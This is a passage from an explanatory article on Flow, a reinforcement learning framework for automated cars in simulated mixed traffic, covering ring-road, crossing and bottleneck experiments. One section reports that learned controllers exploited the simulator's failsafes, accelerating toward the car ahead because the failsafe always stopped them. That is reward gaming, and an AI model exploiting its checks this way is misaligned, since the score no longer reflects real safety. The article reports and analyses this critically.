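# Flow: reinforcement learning for traffic that mixes automated and human-driven cars

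## What is Flow, and how does it train a car to improve traffic?

Flow is an open-source software framework for designing and testing the controllers of automated cars in simulated traffic. Cathy Wu, Aboudy Kreidieh, Eugene Vinitsky, Kanaad Parvate and Alexandre Bayen built it at the University of California, Berkeley, from 2017 onward. Flow connects SUMO, a free traffic simulator that models each vehicle individually, to libraries for deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to earn a high score. A researcher who uses Flow describes a road and the cars on it, lets the learning program control one or more of those cars, and scores the program by how well the traffic as a whole moves.

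The group built Flow because few studies of automated vehicles (AVs) had looked at traffic in which some vehicles are automated and people drive the rest. Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues (2017), in *Flow*, call this mixed autonomy. They place it in the long stretch between "isolated autonomy", where AVs are too few to affect the traffic around them, and "full autonomy", where every vehicle is automated and the main task is to coordinate them. Both of those already had a large literature. It was also unclear whether the effects of automation would be good or bad. One estimate they cite is that automated fleets could cut American fuel consumption by as much as 40% or raise it by as much as 100%.

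Mixed autonomy also lacks an obvious standard of success. Engineers can judge a single self-driving car against a competent human driver, but that comparison is of little use for traffic as a whole, because competent human drivers cause jams.

### Jams without obstacles

The standard demonstration dates from 2008. Yuki Sugiyama, a physicist at Nagoya University, and colleagues put 22 cars on a circular track 230 m around and asked the drivers to go steadily at 30 km/h. According to the Institute of Physics (2008), in *An accident?*, traffic flowed freely at first, but then small variations in speed built up from car to car until some drivers stopped briefly. The track had no obstacle, junction or lane change that could have caused this. The drivers had formed a stop-and-go wave, a band of braking that travels backwards while the cars drive forwards through it.

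Members of the same group later moved indoors, to a 314 m circuit in a baseball stadium, and varied the number of cars from 10 to 40. Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013), in *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, found smooth traffic with 25 cars and jams from 28 upward, although smooth flow also occurred with 28 to 30. This puts the critical density between 0.08 and 0.09 cars per metre, below the 2008 ring's density of about 0.096. On the first day, though, the variation in speed did not grow with density, even with 40 cars on the track. The researchers attributed this to extremely cautious drivers and dropped most of that day's data. The first-day result is relevant to mixed autonomy because it suggests that the way people drive can decide whether a dense ring jams.

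In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) tested whether changing how one car drives is enough to smooth out stop-and-go waves. They used a 260 m ring with 21 cars in two runs and 22 in the third, so the usual description of one automated car among 21 human drivers fits only the third. A person steered the test car in every run, and software set its speed in two of them. The researchers told the other drivers to drive as if in rush hour and to close any gap that opened, so that nobody would smooth out the wave by accident. They let a wave form and then switched on the control.

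In the first run the car used a rule called FollowerStopper, which holds a fixed target speed unless the gap ahead becomes too short. With a target of 7.5 m/s, the spread of speeds on the ring fell by 81% and fuel consumption by 42.5%. Hard braking fell from 8.58 events per vehicle per kilometre to 0.12. When the researchers raised the target to 8 m/s, faster than the traffic was moving, the wave came back. In the second run a trained driver did the same job by hand and cut fuel consumption by 22%. In the third, a controller set its target speed from the car's average speed over the previous 38 seconds and cut fuel consumption by 28%.

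The evidence on throughput is much weaker. The number of cars passing per hour rose by 14% in the first run and 10% in the second, but fell by 2.5% in the third. The highest flow of the first run, 2,133 cars per hour, came after the researchers had switched the controller off. Each percentage comes from a single run and compares the best stretch of control with the stretch when the wave was active. One car can clearly calm traffic on a ring and save fuel, but it is less certain that it gets more cars through. This matters for Flow because its cars usually learn to raise average speed, and on a ring with a fixed number of cars, throughput is density times average speed.

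### Learning from a reward

Stern's team wrote the rules for their car by hand. In Flow, reinforcement learning searches for the rule. Take a simulated ring with 22 cars, one of them automated. The *state* is the position and speed of all 22. The AV receives only an *observation*, which in this task consists of its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. Its *action* is an acceleration. After every step the program computes a *reward*, here the average speed of all the cars, sometimes less a penalty for harsh acceleration. An *episode* lasts between 150 and 300 simulated seconds, and then the ring starts afresh. The controller is a neural network that turns observations into actions, and training consists of adjusting its weights, written θ, to raise the expected total reward

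$$\eta(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots+\gamma^T r_T\right].$$

The subscripts number the steps of the episode, from 0 to $T$, and each $r$ is the reward for that step. The discount factor γ, at most 1, makes later rewards count somewhat less.

The reward covers every car, so an AV gains little by rushing up to the car in front and braking. The program doesn't need a definition of a wave, because if the AV hangs back for a few seconds and the wave dies, the whole ring speeds up and the reward stays higher for the rest of the episode.

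To adjust the weights, Wu and colleagues used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a policy-gradient method that John Schulman and colleagues had published in 2015. During training the network outputs a probability distribution over accelerations, so that the car tries slightly different ones in similar situations. The program runs a batch of episodes and estimates an advantage $\hat{A}_t$ for each action: how much better things went afterwards than they usually go from that situation. It then shifts the weights in the direction

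$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)\,\hat{A}_t\right],$$

which makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less so. Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$ is the probability that the controller assigns to action $a_t$ after observation $o_t$. The trouble with the plain version is step size. One overlarge update can ruin the controller, and the next batch of data then comes from a car that drives badly. TRPO limits each update by capping the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, between the old controller and the new.

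### The simulated human driver

The other 21 cars need a rule too. On the ring they follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used to reproduce jams on German freeways. In the form that Flow uses, a driver's acceleration is

$$\frac{dv}{dt}=a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right],\qquad s^*=s_0+\max\left(0,\;vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}\right).$$

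Here $v$ is the car's speed and $s$ is the bumper-to-bumper gap to the car ahead. The driver wants to travel at $v_0$ on an empty road, keeps a gap of $s_0$ at a standstill, and adds a time headway of $T$ seconds when moving. The maximum acceleration is $a$, and the comfortable braking rate is $b$. The exponent δ, which Treiber and colleagues set to 4, controls how acceleration falls as the car nears $v_0$. The first two terms in the bracket accelerate the car towards $v_0$. The third makes it brake when the gap $s$ is short compared with the desired gap $s^*$.

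Treiber and colleagues define $\Delta v$ as the driver's own speed minus the leader's, so it is positive when the driver is closing in. Wu and colleagues define it as the leader's speed minus the driver's own, which does not fit the formula they print. Suppose a car doing 5 m/s comes up behind one doing 3 m/s, with $s_0$ = 2 m, $T$ = 1 s, $a$ = 1 m/s² and $b$ = 1.5 m/s². With Treiber's sign, the desired gap grows from 7 m to about 11 m and the driver brakes. With the opposite sign, it shrinks to about 3 m, so the driver would leave less room as the risk of a collision rose.

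The formula also gives a benchmark for the ring, the uniform-flow speed. If 22 cars, each 5 m long, are spaced evenly around 260 m, every gap is 6.82 m. In steady traffic $\Delta v$ is zero, and at low speeds the gap is very nearly $s_0 + vT$. With a standstill gap of 2 m and a headway of 1 s, the speed is 4.82 m/s, the figure Wu and colleagues give for this ring. Simulated human drivers do not hold this speed, because the even spacing is unstable and small disturbances grow into waves.

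To test the IDM, Treiber and colleagues examined about 100 traffic breakdowns and simulated representative ones on stretches of up to 13 km, using only measurements from the two ends as input. The model reproduced the kinds of jam that formed in between, but the match was qualitative. The simulation used identical drivers in a single lane, and the researchers wrote that closer numerical agreement would need different types of driver or another parameter. A percentage gain measured among IDM drivers therefore deserves less confidence than the finding that waves form and can be damped.

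### Building a task and running it

Wu and colleagues split every traffic problem into seven modules, which a researcher can swap separately.

| Module | What the researcher chooses | Ring example |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Road layout | A one-lane circle |
| Actors | Vehicles and other controllable things, such as traffic lights | 21 human-driven cars and one AV |
| Observer | The part of the state that each AV receives | Own speed, leader's speed, gap |
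| Control laws | The rule each actor follows | IDM for the human drivers, a neural network for the AV |
| Dynamics | Further rules of movement, such as lane changing and right of way | A failsafe against crashes |
| Metrics | The reward and the measures for evaluation | Average speed of all cars |
| Initialisation | Starting positions | Even spacing, with or without random shifts |

To study a junction, a researcher replaces the road network and adds right-of-way rules, but can keep the same driver model. Flow can also import real street maps from OpenStreetMap. It can give simulated human drivers a reaction delay by queuing each computed action and carrying it out some steps later.

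In each step, SUMO reports the positions and speeds of the vehicles. The observer module picks out the AV's three numbers, the neural network computes the AV's acceleration from them, and the IDM computes one for each human-driven car. Flow then converts each acceleration into a speed for the next instant. For example, a car at 4 m/s with an acceleration of 0.5 m/s² and a step of a tenth of a second gets 4.05 m/s. Flow sends these speeds to SUMO through TraCI, the simulator's control interface for outside programs. SUMO moves the cars, Flow computes the reward, and the learning library stores the observation, action and reward for the next update. At that step length, a 300-second episode has 3,000 steps.

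Before a speed takes effect, a failsafe may lower it. Flow's own version assumes that the leader could brake at the maximum rate $d$ at any moment and finds the highest speed from which the follower, after a delay τ, could still stop in time:

$$v_{\text{safe}}\,\tau+\frac{v_{\text{safe}}^2}{2d}=s+\frac{v_{\text{lead}}^2}{2d}.$$

SUMO experiments end when cars collide, so a failsafe rule of this kind is practically necessary. The failsafe applies to learned controllers as well as to the human model, so a learned car in Flow may avoid collisions as much because of the failsafe as because of its training.

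Much of the engineering went into making this loop fast and reliable. SUMO had no connection to reinforcement learning libraries, and its built-in driver models suited time steps of one second, while the group wanted steps of 10 to 100 milliseconds. *Flow* (Kheterpal, Parvate and colleagues, 2018) describes running many simulations in parallel, handling collisions without losing the whole training run, and using SUMO's subscriptions to fetch data with less overhead.

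### Why learn without a traffic model?

Control engineers usually derive a controller from equations that describe the traffic. Wu and colleagues objected that the equations change with the problem. Highway flow calls for partial differential equations, car-following for ordinary ones, and intersections for queueing theory, and a method built for one often fails in another. A road with junctions, lane changes and unpredictable drivers involves all three at once. TRPO avoids this difficulty because it needs only a simulator that accepts actions and returns observations and rewards. The researcher can make the traffic as complicated as the simulator allows, and choose any reward, without redoing the mathematics.

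The term "model-free" is slightly misleading here. The learning algorithm uses no traffic equations, but the simulator does, and any error in the IDM or the lane-changing rules affects what the car learns. An engineer who derives a controller from a simple model can sometimes prove that it will damp every small disturbance, or that no controller could do better. Policy-gradient training provides no such proof and finds, at best, a controller that small changes to its weights would not improve. Wu and colleagues listed as open questions when deep reinforcement learning cannot match classical control's guarantees on stability and safety, and how much an inaccurate simulator distorts the result. They used classical theory as a benchmark, comparing their learned cars with the uniform-flow speed and with Stern's two controllers.

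### The project since 2017

The group published a prototype and posted its main preprint in 2017. The SUMO conference paper followed in June 2018, with Nishant Kheterpal as first author. Flow then worked with two learning libraries: rllab, which the group had used in its early experiments, and RLlib, which spreads training over many processors. It later added support for Aimsun, a commercial traffic simulator. Wu is first author of the main article and had moved to MIT by its 2020 revision. Bayen is last author on both papers, which in engineering usually indicates the senior researcher. Leah Dickstein and Nathan Mandi did early prototyping, and Daniel Work, one of the leaders of the Stern experiment, advised on the ring.

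The main article appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* in 2022 with a different headline claim from the preprint. The preprint reported that learned controllers beat human driving "by at least 40%" at AV shares of 5–10%. The journal version, *Flow* (Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2022), reports that they improve average speed by "up to 57%" at shares of 4–7%. Although the number is larger and the share smaller, the journal claim is more cautious because it gives a maximum improvement instead of a minimum.

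The *Flow* project page, by Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues, links to the public code and documentation. Wu's group at MIT later produced IntersectionZoo, a 2024 benchmark in which automated cars learn to drive in ways that save fuel in simulations of real American intersections with traffic lights.

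## What did the learned cars do on ring roads and at a crossing?

### One automated car among 22

The central experiment in the 2020 version of the main article uses a one-lane ring with 21 simulated human drivers and one AV. Wu and colleagues wanted a single controller that would work at many traffic densities, so they trained it on rings of random length between 220 and 270 m and tested it on rings of 210 to 290 m. The number of cars stayed at 22, so a shorter ring meant denser traffic. The AV used only its three local measurements and did not receive the length of the ring.

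An episode lasted 300 simulated seconds. The cars started at rest and evenly spaced, and random noise in the human drivers' accelerations made the spacing uneven. For the first 75 seconds the AV followed the IDM like the other cars, which gave a stop-and-go wave time to form. Then the learned controller took over. The reward was the average speed of all the cars minus 0.1 times the size of the AV's acceleration, so braking at 1 m/s² reduced the reward as much as lowering the average speed by 0.1 m/s. Training used 6 million samples. At ten steps per simulated second, that is 2,000 episodes, or about a week of simulated driving.

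The target was uniform-flow speed, which is 4.82 m/s at 260 m. The same calculation for a ring of length $L$ metres gives roughly

$$v \approx \frac{L-110}{22}-2.$$

This gives a speed of 3.0 m/s on a 220 m ring and 5.3 m/s on a 270 m ring. Over the full test range, the speed ranges from 2.5 to 6.2 m/s, so no fixed target speed could suit every ring.

Wu and colleagues trained two small neural networks. One, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), reacts only to the current observation. It has two hidden layers of three units each, with 28 weights and biases in total. The other, a gated recurrent unit (GRU), has five hidden units that carry information from one step to the next. Both kept traffic very close to uniform-flow speed at all the training densities, and close to it on shorter and longer rings not used in training. These results are averages over the last 100 seconds of ten runs per density.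 Memory was not necessary, since the MLP did well without it, but the GRU got the 260 m ring up to speed fastest.

Stern's two hand-written controllers did worse. Someone has to choose FollowerStopper's target speed. On the simulated 260 m ring, the highest fixed target that calmed traffic was 4.15 m/s, about 14% below the uniform-flow speed of 4.82 m/s. With a higher target, the waves often persisted, even when the target was well below the uniform-flow speed. Wu and colleagues could sometimes reach that speed by calming the ring at a lower target first and then raising it. That helps in a simulation, but someone must already know what speed the road can support.

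The other controller, PI with Saturation, estimates a suitable speed from its own recent average and adds up to 1 m/s to catch up when the gap ahead is large. It did well at 260 m, the length Stern's team had calibrated it for, and on longer rings. In denser traffic its speed fell almost to that of the uncontrolled stop-and-go ring. This may be partly because its thresholds for catching up are fixed at 7 and 30 m, while evenly spaced cars on a 220 m ring have gaps of only 5 m.

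The comparison somewhat favours the learned cars, because they were trained at a range of densities with the same driver model used in the test, while the hand-written rules kept settings chosen for one density. Still, it shows that three local measurements contain enough information to calm traffic on this ring at many densities, which was not obvious beforehand.

*The Lord of the Ring Road* (Chou, Bagabaldo and Bayen, 2022) made a broader comparison of ten published AV controllers, using more than 3,000 simulations in Flow. It measured the time to calm the ring, the largest gap, the distance travelled and the fuel economy. The AVs drove either in a row, from one car up to the whole ring, or spaced evenly among the human drivers, from two cars up to 11. More AVs generally helped, although one controller showed the opposite trend. For most controllers, the arrangement of the AVs made no consistent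 difference, particularly when the AVs did not cooperate. The reinforcement learning controller improved traffic most consistently across all the arrangements and shares. It was not necessarily best on every measure, and Bayen is one of Flow's creators, but the finding agrees with the density tests that hand-written rules are more sensitive to the conditions they were tuned for.

### Platoons that beat the "theoretical" limit

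With several AVs on the road, the learned driving did more than damp waves. *Emergent Behaviors in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2017) calls the behaviours emergent because the reward concerned the speed of the traffic and nobody had programmed the manoeuvres. Control engineers already knew some of them, including platooning, in which AVs follow one another closely in a row. The paper reports that platooning took traffic past a "theoretical velocity limit".

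The main article tests this on a 230 m ring with 22 cars. Three to 11 of them are AVs, placed one behind another, and the controller observes the positions and speeds of all the cars. The uniform-flow speed on this ring is 3.45 m/s. With three AVs, traffic reached 3.70 m/s, and with 11 it reached 4.44 m/s.

The limit is the speed at which 22 *human* drivers could travel steadily, so it assumes that every car keeps a human gap. An AV doesn't have to. The 22 cars occupy 110 m of the ring and leave 120 m for gaps. If $m$ AVs each keep a gap $g$, and each human driver keeps $v+2$ metres, then

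$$(22-m)(v+2)+m\,g=120.$$

At 3.70 m/s the 19 human drivers need a gap of 5.7 m each, or 108.3 m altogether. That leaves 11.7 m for the three AVs, or 3.9 m each. At 4.44 m/s the 11 human drivers need 6.44 m each, which leaves about 4.5 m for each AV. In both cases an AV follows about 2 m closer than a person would at the same speed. This gives the human drivers longer gaps, and in the IDM a longer gap means a higher speed.

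Platooning therefore adds speed even after the waves have gone, but the gain depends heavily on the number of AVs. Eleven AVs, half the traffic, raised the speed by 29% over uniform flow. By the same equation, a single AV following closely on this ring could raise it by less than 8%. Even if that AV left no gap in front of it, the other 21 drivers would each have a gap of 5.71 m and travel at 3.71 m/s.

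### Two lanes and a crossing

On a two-lane ring, an AV directly controls only the cars behind it in its own lane, and human drivers can move into any large gap ahead of it. In plots from an earlier version of the single-lane experiment, the learned cars opened larger gaps than Stern's controllers while they calmed the wave, and the MLP opened the largest. No other car can move into these gaps on a single lane, but Wu and colleagues suggested that a reward for multi-lane traffic might need to discourage them.

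Wu and colleagues' two-lane ring had 44 cars, six of them automated. For each AV, the network produced an acceleration and a number between −1 and 1, which Flow rounded to a move left, no move or a move right. Their web page for the 2017 paper reports that the AVs spread out over the two lanes and calmed traffic in both. Most classical results for ring roads assume a single lane, so they offer little to compare with this.

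At a crossing, unlike on a ring road, cars are delayed because they have to wait for cross traffic. The figure-eight network joins two loops into one closed route that crosses itself, and SUMO applies a right-of-way rule at the junction that works much like a stop sign. A single AV among 14 cars learned to control the spacing of the traffic by using the way people follow the car ahead. A line of cars can pass without stopping if no one is arriving from the other direction, so a well-spaced line loses less time than cars scattered around the loops. With more AVs, the learned controller wove the two streams through each other.

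The single AV benefits from the closed network, as it does on the ring. It meets the same 13 drivers on every lap, so the spacing it creates can last. On an open road, each driver passes through once, so an AV would have to keep recreating that spacing with new cars. The AV also benefits from simulated human drivers who follow predictably.

### Where the 40% and 57% come from

The results table in the 2020 version helps explain the change from "at least 40%" in the 2019 and 2020 versions to "up to 57%" in the final abstract.

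| Road | AVs | AV share | Speed gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-lane ring | 3 of 22 | 13.6% | 4.07% | Uniform flow |
| Two-lane ring | 6 of 44 | 13.6% | 6.09% | Uniform flow |
| Figure-eight | 1 of 14 | 7.1% | 57.45% | All-human traffic |

The 57% comes from one AV at one simulated crossing, the figure-eight, and none of the ring results in the table is close to it. The 4–7% share of AVs in the final abstract matches one AV in 22 cars on the ring (4.5%) and one in 14 at the crossing (7.1%).

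The older claim fits the table less well. Two of the three gains in the table are far below 40%, and both come from rings with an AV share above the claimed 5–10%. The baselines explain part of this shortfall. Wu and colleagues note that they compared the rings with uniform flow, which human drivers do not maintain, and the crossing with the traffic that simulated human drivers produce. Waves slow an all-human ring to below uniform-flow speed, so the ring gains would be larger if measured against all-human traffic. The table does not give those figures, so a reader cannot derive "at least 40%" from it.

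The table and the text also don't match in places. The table lists a 4.07% gain for three AVs, but a rise from 3.45 to 3.70 m/s is 7.2%. A 4.07% gain would give 3.59 m/s. The discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion that platooning beats uniform flow, but these percentages aren't reliable to two decimal places.

The ring and the crossing offer different kinds of support for the claim that a small share of AVs can reshape traffic. On the ring, one AV among 22 cars can remove a wave and restore the speed that the drivers' own habits allow, but going much faster takes many more AVs. The large gain with a 7% share of AVs at the crossing depends on a bottleneck where better timing saves a lot of waiting.

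### Failsafes and missing guarantees

Wu and colleagues also found that learned controllers exploited the simulator's failsafes. If Flow or SUMO always stops a car in time, its controller can raise its score by accelerating towards the car ahead, without learning to brake. Such a controller could drive well in the simulator but crash on a road where the failsafe is missing or works differently.

The problem especially affects platooning, where the gain comes from short gaps. When two cars travel at the same speed $v$, Flow's failsafe formula permits any gap of at least $v\tau$, where $\tau$ is the assumed reaction delay. At 4 m/s, a one-second delay requires a gap of 4 m, and a half-second delay requires 2 m. The safety settings can therefore limit how fast a platoon makes the traffic go. Because a speed record on the ring depends partly on these settings, a researcher comparing two controllers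 has to keep them the same.

The main article reports average speeds over repeated simulations. These averages cannot rule out rare failures, nor do they guarantee stability or safety, which the article left as open questions. Control theorists have proved some of what the simulations suggest about the ring, but for simpler cars and under different assumptions.

### What control theory can prove about the ring

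Zheng, Wang and Li (2018), in *Smoothing Traffic Flow via Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, studied a ring with one AV and any number of identical human drivers. They considered small departures from steady traffic, for which a linear equation approximates each driver's response:

$$\dot{\tilde v}_i=\alpha_1\tilde s_i-\alpha_2\tilde v_i+\alpha_3\tilde v_{i-1}.$$

Here $\tilde s_i$ and $\tilde v_i$ are the departures of a car's spacing and speed from their steady values, and $\tilde v_{i-1}$ is the same for the speed of the car ahead. The three coefficients measure how strongly the driver reacts to each. An all-human ring is stable if

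$$\alpha_2^2-\alpha_3^2-2\alpha_1\ge 0,$$

and otherwise small disturbances may grow into waves. For the IDM on the 260 m ring, with a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s² and comfortable braking of 1.5 m/s², the left side is about −0.16. This agrees with the waves in Flow's simulations.

To find out what an AV can do about it, Zheng and colleagues split the motion of the ring into wave patterns, from one long wave around the whole circle to short ones between neighbouring cars. The AV cannot change the total of all the spacings, because the ring has a fixed length, but a constant total does no harm. Every other pattern either responds to the AV's acceleration or dies out by itself. One AV can therefore stabilise the linearised ring with any number of cars, as long as the drivers speed up and slow down for the usual reasons.

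The proof also bears on platooning. If the AV keeps a shorter gap, the human drivers have more room and can settle at a higher speed, until the AV can't shorten its gap any further. In Zheng and colleagues' simulations, traffic with 5% AVs ran more than 6% faster, a modest gain similar to the 8% ceiling for one AV on Flow's 230 m ring.

Zheng's AV had much better information than Flow's because it observed the spacing and speed of every car. The proof also placed no limit on how strongly it could react. The theorem shows that a suitable controller exists under those conditions, but it does not establish whether a particular 28-parameter network is stable. Flow's AV took over after a full wave had formed, when the linear approximation may no longer hold, so the simulations cover a situation that the proof does not.

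Giammarino, Baldi and colleagues, in *Traffic Flow on a Ring with a Single Autonomous Vehicle*, regard the theory of such experiments as largely incomplete. Most studies of mixed traffic examine whether disturbances eventually die out. Even when they do, the slowdown from a light tap on the brakes can grow as it passes from car to car before it fades, so a driver in the middle may have to brake hard. The researchers describe a trade-off between preventing this growth and using few AVs.

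Realistic limits on the AV weaken the one-car result further. *How many autonomous vehicles are required to stabilize traffic flow?* (Bahavarnia and Taha, 2024) sets upper and lower bounds on how strongly an AV may respond. Within those bounds, a given number of AVs can no longer stabilise an arbitrarily large number of human drivers.

Bahavarnia and Taha (2026) later calculated, in *Stabilizing Traffic Flow Via Autonomous Vehicles*, how many AVs it takes to stabilize traffic on a ring road. The AVs react only to their own speed and to the car ahead, much like the AV in Flow's main experiment. A ring with 24 identical human drivers needed four AVs, or 14% of the cars. When the drivers' responses varied randomly by up to 15%, it needed five. With 12 drivers who varied by up to 5%, one AV was enough, but that ring was barely unstable even without it. A disturbance there would take more than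 four minutes to grow by a factor of 2.7, compared with about half a minute among the 24 drivers with varied responses.

These counts do not apply directly to Flow, because the identical drivers in the 2026 model have a value of −0.445 on the stability expression, considerably worse than the −0.16 for Flow's drivers at 260 m, and the analysis again holds only for small disturbances. The analysis does show the drawbacks of using as few AVs as possible. With one AV instead of three among the 12 drivers, cars strayed 28% further from their steady positions, and the stability radius, the largest model error the ring can tolerate before it becomes unstable, fell by 92%.

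## What did the 2018 benchmarks test, and what did they expose?

Much everyday congestion begins at ramps, traffic lights and narrowing lanes, which ring roads lack. In *Benchmarks for reinforcement learning in mixed-autonomy traffic*, Vinitsky, Kreidieh and colleagues (2018) built four standard tasks around these features within Flow. They wanted to give traffic research fixed problems on which different groups could compare their algorithms, as the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games, had done for reinforcement learning. In each task, one central controller commands every AV or traffic light.

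### Four tasks in 11 variants

| Task | Variants | Controlled | Observed | Rewarded in training | Scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure eight | 1, 7 or 14 AVs among 14 cars | Each AV's acceleration | Position and speed of every car | Speeds near a high target | Average speed |
| On-ramp merge | 10%, 25% or 33% AVs | Each AV's acceleration | Each AV's speed, and the speeds and gaps of the cars ahead and behind | Speeds near a high target, less a penalty for short gaps | Average speed |
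| Traffic-light grid | 3×3 or 5×5 junctions | When each light switches | Cars, lights, and the density and speed on each road | Speeds near a high target | Average delay per car |
| Bottleneck | One exit lane without lane changing, one with it, or three without it | Maximum speed of the AVs in each stretch of lane | Traffic in each stretch, and recent outflow | Recent outflow | Cars leaving per hour |

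In the merge benchmark, human drivers enter a single-lane highway from a ramp and force the cars there to brake, which starts stop-and-go waves. The number of AVs on the highway changes as cars come and go, but a neural network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs. The task therefore reserves slots for a fixed number of AVs and fills empty slots with zeros. Any extra AVs follow the human driver model.

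The grid benchmark has no AVs. It tests how well the algorithms coordinate many traffic lights, so its results don't show what a small share of AVs can do.

Three of the tasks use a reward that compares the list of all cars' speeds, $v$, with a target speed $v_{\text{des}}$:

$$r=\frac{\max\left(\lVert v_{\text{des}}\mathbf{1}\rVert-\lVert v_{\text{des}}\mathbf{1}-v\rVert,\;0\right)}{\lVert v_{\text{des}}\mathbf{1}\rVert}.$$

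The double bars denote ordinary Euclidean length, so one large shortfall lowers the reward more than several small ones with the same total. For example, with two cars and a target of 20 m/s, the reward is 0.5 if both travel at 10 m/s. If one travels at 20 m/s and the other stands still, the average speed is the same but the reward falls to 0.29. The bottleneck's reward does not penalize uneven speeds in this way, because it only counts the cars that leave.

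The training rewards differ from the final scores. In *Autonomous vehicles for social good*, Vinitsky (2019) calls the rewards proxies and treats the scores as the measures that matter for congestion.

### The capacity drop

The bottleneck is a small model of the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge, where traffic leaving the toll plaza merges into fewer lanes in two stages. In the smallest version, four lanes become two and then one, and 10% of the cars are AVs.

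Once a queue forms on roads like this, fewer cars per hour can get through than before, an effect called capacity drop. *Empirical Validation of Continuum Traffic Flow Model of Capacity Drop* (2025) puts the loss at about 10% on expressways and cites the hypothesis that it happens at sags and tunnels because cars at the head of the queue accelerate too slowly. In some models of merges, the drop results from the limited acceleration of slow cars joining the road, according to *Capacity drop accounting for microscopic vehicle interaction effects* (2026).

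The size of the drop is uncertain. *Revisiting the empirical fundamental relationship of traffic flow for highways* (2021) collects measurements ranging from 2% to 25%, and adds that urban economists have questioned whether the drop exists. Anderson and Davis (2020), for instance, averaged data over several hundred days to compare capacity before and after queues formed.

Vinitsky, Lichtle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Mixed Autonomy Traffic Flow With Decentralized Autonomous Vehicles and Multi-Agent RL*, measured the simulated drop in a later version of the bottleneck with a different driver model. Traffic flowed freely up to 2,300 cars an hour and almost always jammed above 2,500. Once it had jammed, only about 1,550 cars an hour got out. This loss of about a third is larger than any of the measurements from real highways, so a controller that prevents the jam can improve flow more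 in this simulator than it could on most roads.

Once a jam has formed, with 2,400 cars an hour arriving and 1,550 leaving, the queue grows by about 14 cars a minute. Reducing the inflow to 2,200 would have prevented the jam but cannot clear it, because arrivals still exceed departures. The inflow has to stay below 1,550 until the queue has gone.

AVs can help by holding traffic back before the jam starts. A slow AV delays everyone behind it in its lane, much as a traffic light on a ramp would. In the learned solution Vinitsky describes, the AVs limited how fast cars entered the second narrowing, then accelerated to help those behind them merge.

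### What the algorithms scored

The group tried four learning algorithms. Flow's early experiments had used the first, TRPO. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a simpler related method that limits each update by clipping how much it rewards a change in an action's probability. Evolution strategies (ES) and augmented random search (ARS) make random changes to the controller's weights, run each altered version, and shift the weights towards the changes that scored well, without estimating which individual actions helped. ARS trained a linear controller, and the others trained neural networks.

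After a small search for good settings, the group trained each algorithm for 500 iterations with three random seeds. The scores are averages over 40 runs.

| Task | Best learned score | All-human baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure eight, 1 AV among 14 cars | 8.26 m/s | 4.18 m/s | 98% |
| Merge, 10% AVs | 14.95 m/s | 7.39 m/s | 102% |
| Bottleneck, one exit lane, no lane changing | 1,360 cars/h | 1,023 cars/h | 33% |

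These are the strongest results so far for a small AV share outside a ring, but they somewhat overstate its benefit because each row takes the best of four algorithms. At the bottleneck, outflow varied so much between runs that a controlled run could still have lower outflow than an uncontrolled one. The merge gain depends partly on the simulated ramp drivers, whom Vinitsky describes as pushing in with little concern for the highway traffic. The figure-eight gain is much larger than the 57% in the main Flow article, although both set-ups have one AV among 14 cars, so the percentage must depend heavily on other details of the set-up.

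On the grid, TRPO and PPO did worse than ordinary actuated lights, which switch in response to arriving cars. Vinitsky's post describes the baseline scores as "all sharply worse" than the learned ones, which is wrong for these two algorithms. The post also gives the range of automated-vehicle shares as 7% to 25%, although every car is automated in one figure-eight variant.

The oddest result was that the figure eight ran more slowly when all 14 vehicles were automated than when only one was, the opposite of the pattern in the main Flow article.

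### Why the scores are probably not the best possible

The figure-eight result reflects a failure of training, not a real limit. A controller with 14 AVs could match the one-AV score by making 13 of them drive like people and using the last one as before, so a lower score means that training did not find a controller that exists. Training probably failed because the algorithm has to learn 14 accelerations at once instead of one, and random trial and error seldom produces a well-coordinated set.

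Vinitsky writes that the group was fairly certain, but could not prove, that none of its results were optimal. The group suspected that training had stopped at local optima, which only a large change to the controller could improve on. A jammed bottleneck is a plausible example. Vinitsky, Lichtle and colleagues point out that one car holding back barely affects the jam, so a learner gets little evidence that many cars holding back would clear it.

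The scores are therefore a lower bound on what AVs could achieve in these simulations. They are a poor guide to how the benefit grows with the share of AVs, because adding AVs gives the controller more influence over traffic but also makes the learning problem harder.

A more recent experiment also suggests that standard training can miss better controllers. In *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026) gave the large language model Gemini 3 Pro Python descriptions of a controller's observations, actions and reward. The model wrote ten candidate controllers per round and received feedback on the best one. On a Flow merge task, its rule-based controllers clearly beat PPO within the training budget. The comparison is deliberately uneven, since PPO starts from random weights and the language model may have read about Flow. The task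 also differs from the 2018 merge, so the result does not show how much the 2018 scores could improve.

### Closing a lane

At the bottleneck, ARS learned to raise outflow by stopping the AVs in one lane, which held up everyone behind them while the other lanes moved. This probably works because fewer cars compete at each merge, which keeps traffic below the point where capacity drops. Where the task forbids lane changes, drivers behind a stopped AV can't go around it.

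Vinitsky accepts that this is efficient but says it "severely penalizes some drivers while rewarding others", and notes that the benchmarks leave fairness aside. The controller did what it was rewarded for. The reward counts a car that waits for the whole episode the same as any other car that fails to leave, and makes no distinction between one driver waiting ten minutes and ten drivers waiting one minute each. A city would have to decide how much delay it may impose on a few people to speed up the rest, and then put that limit into the reward.

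### When average speed is the wrong goal

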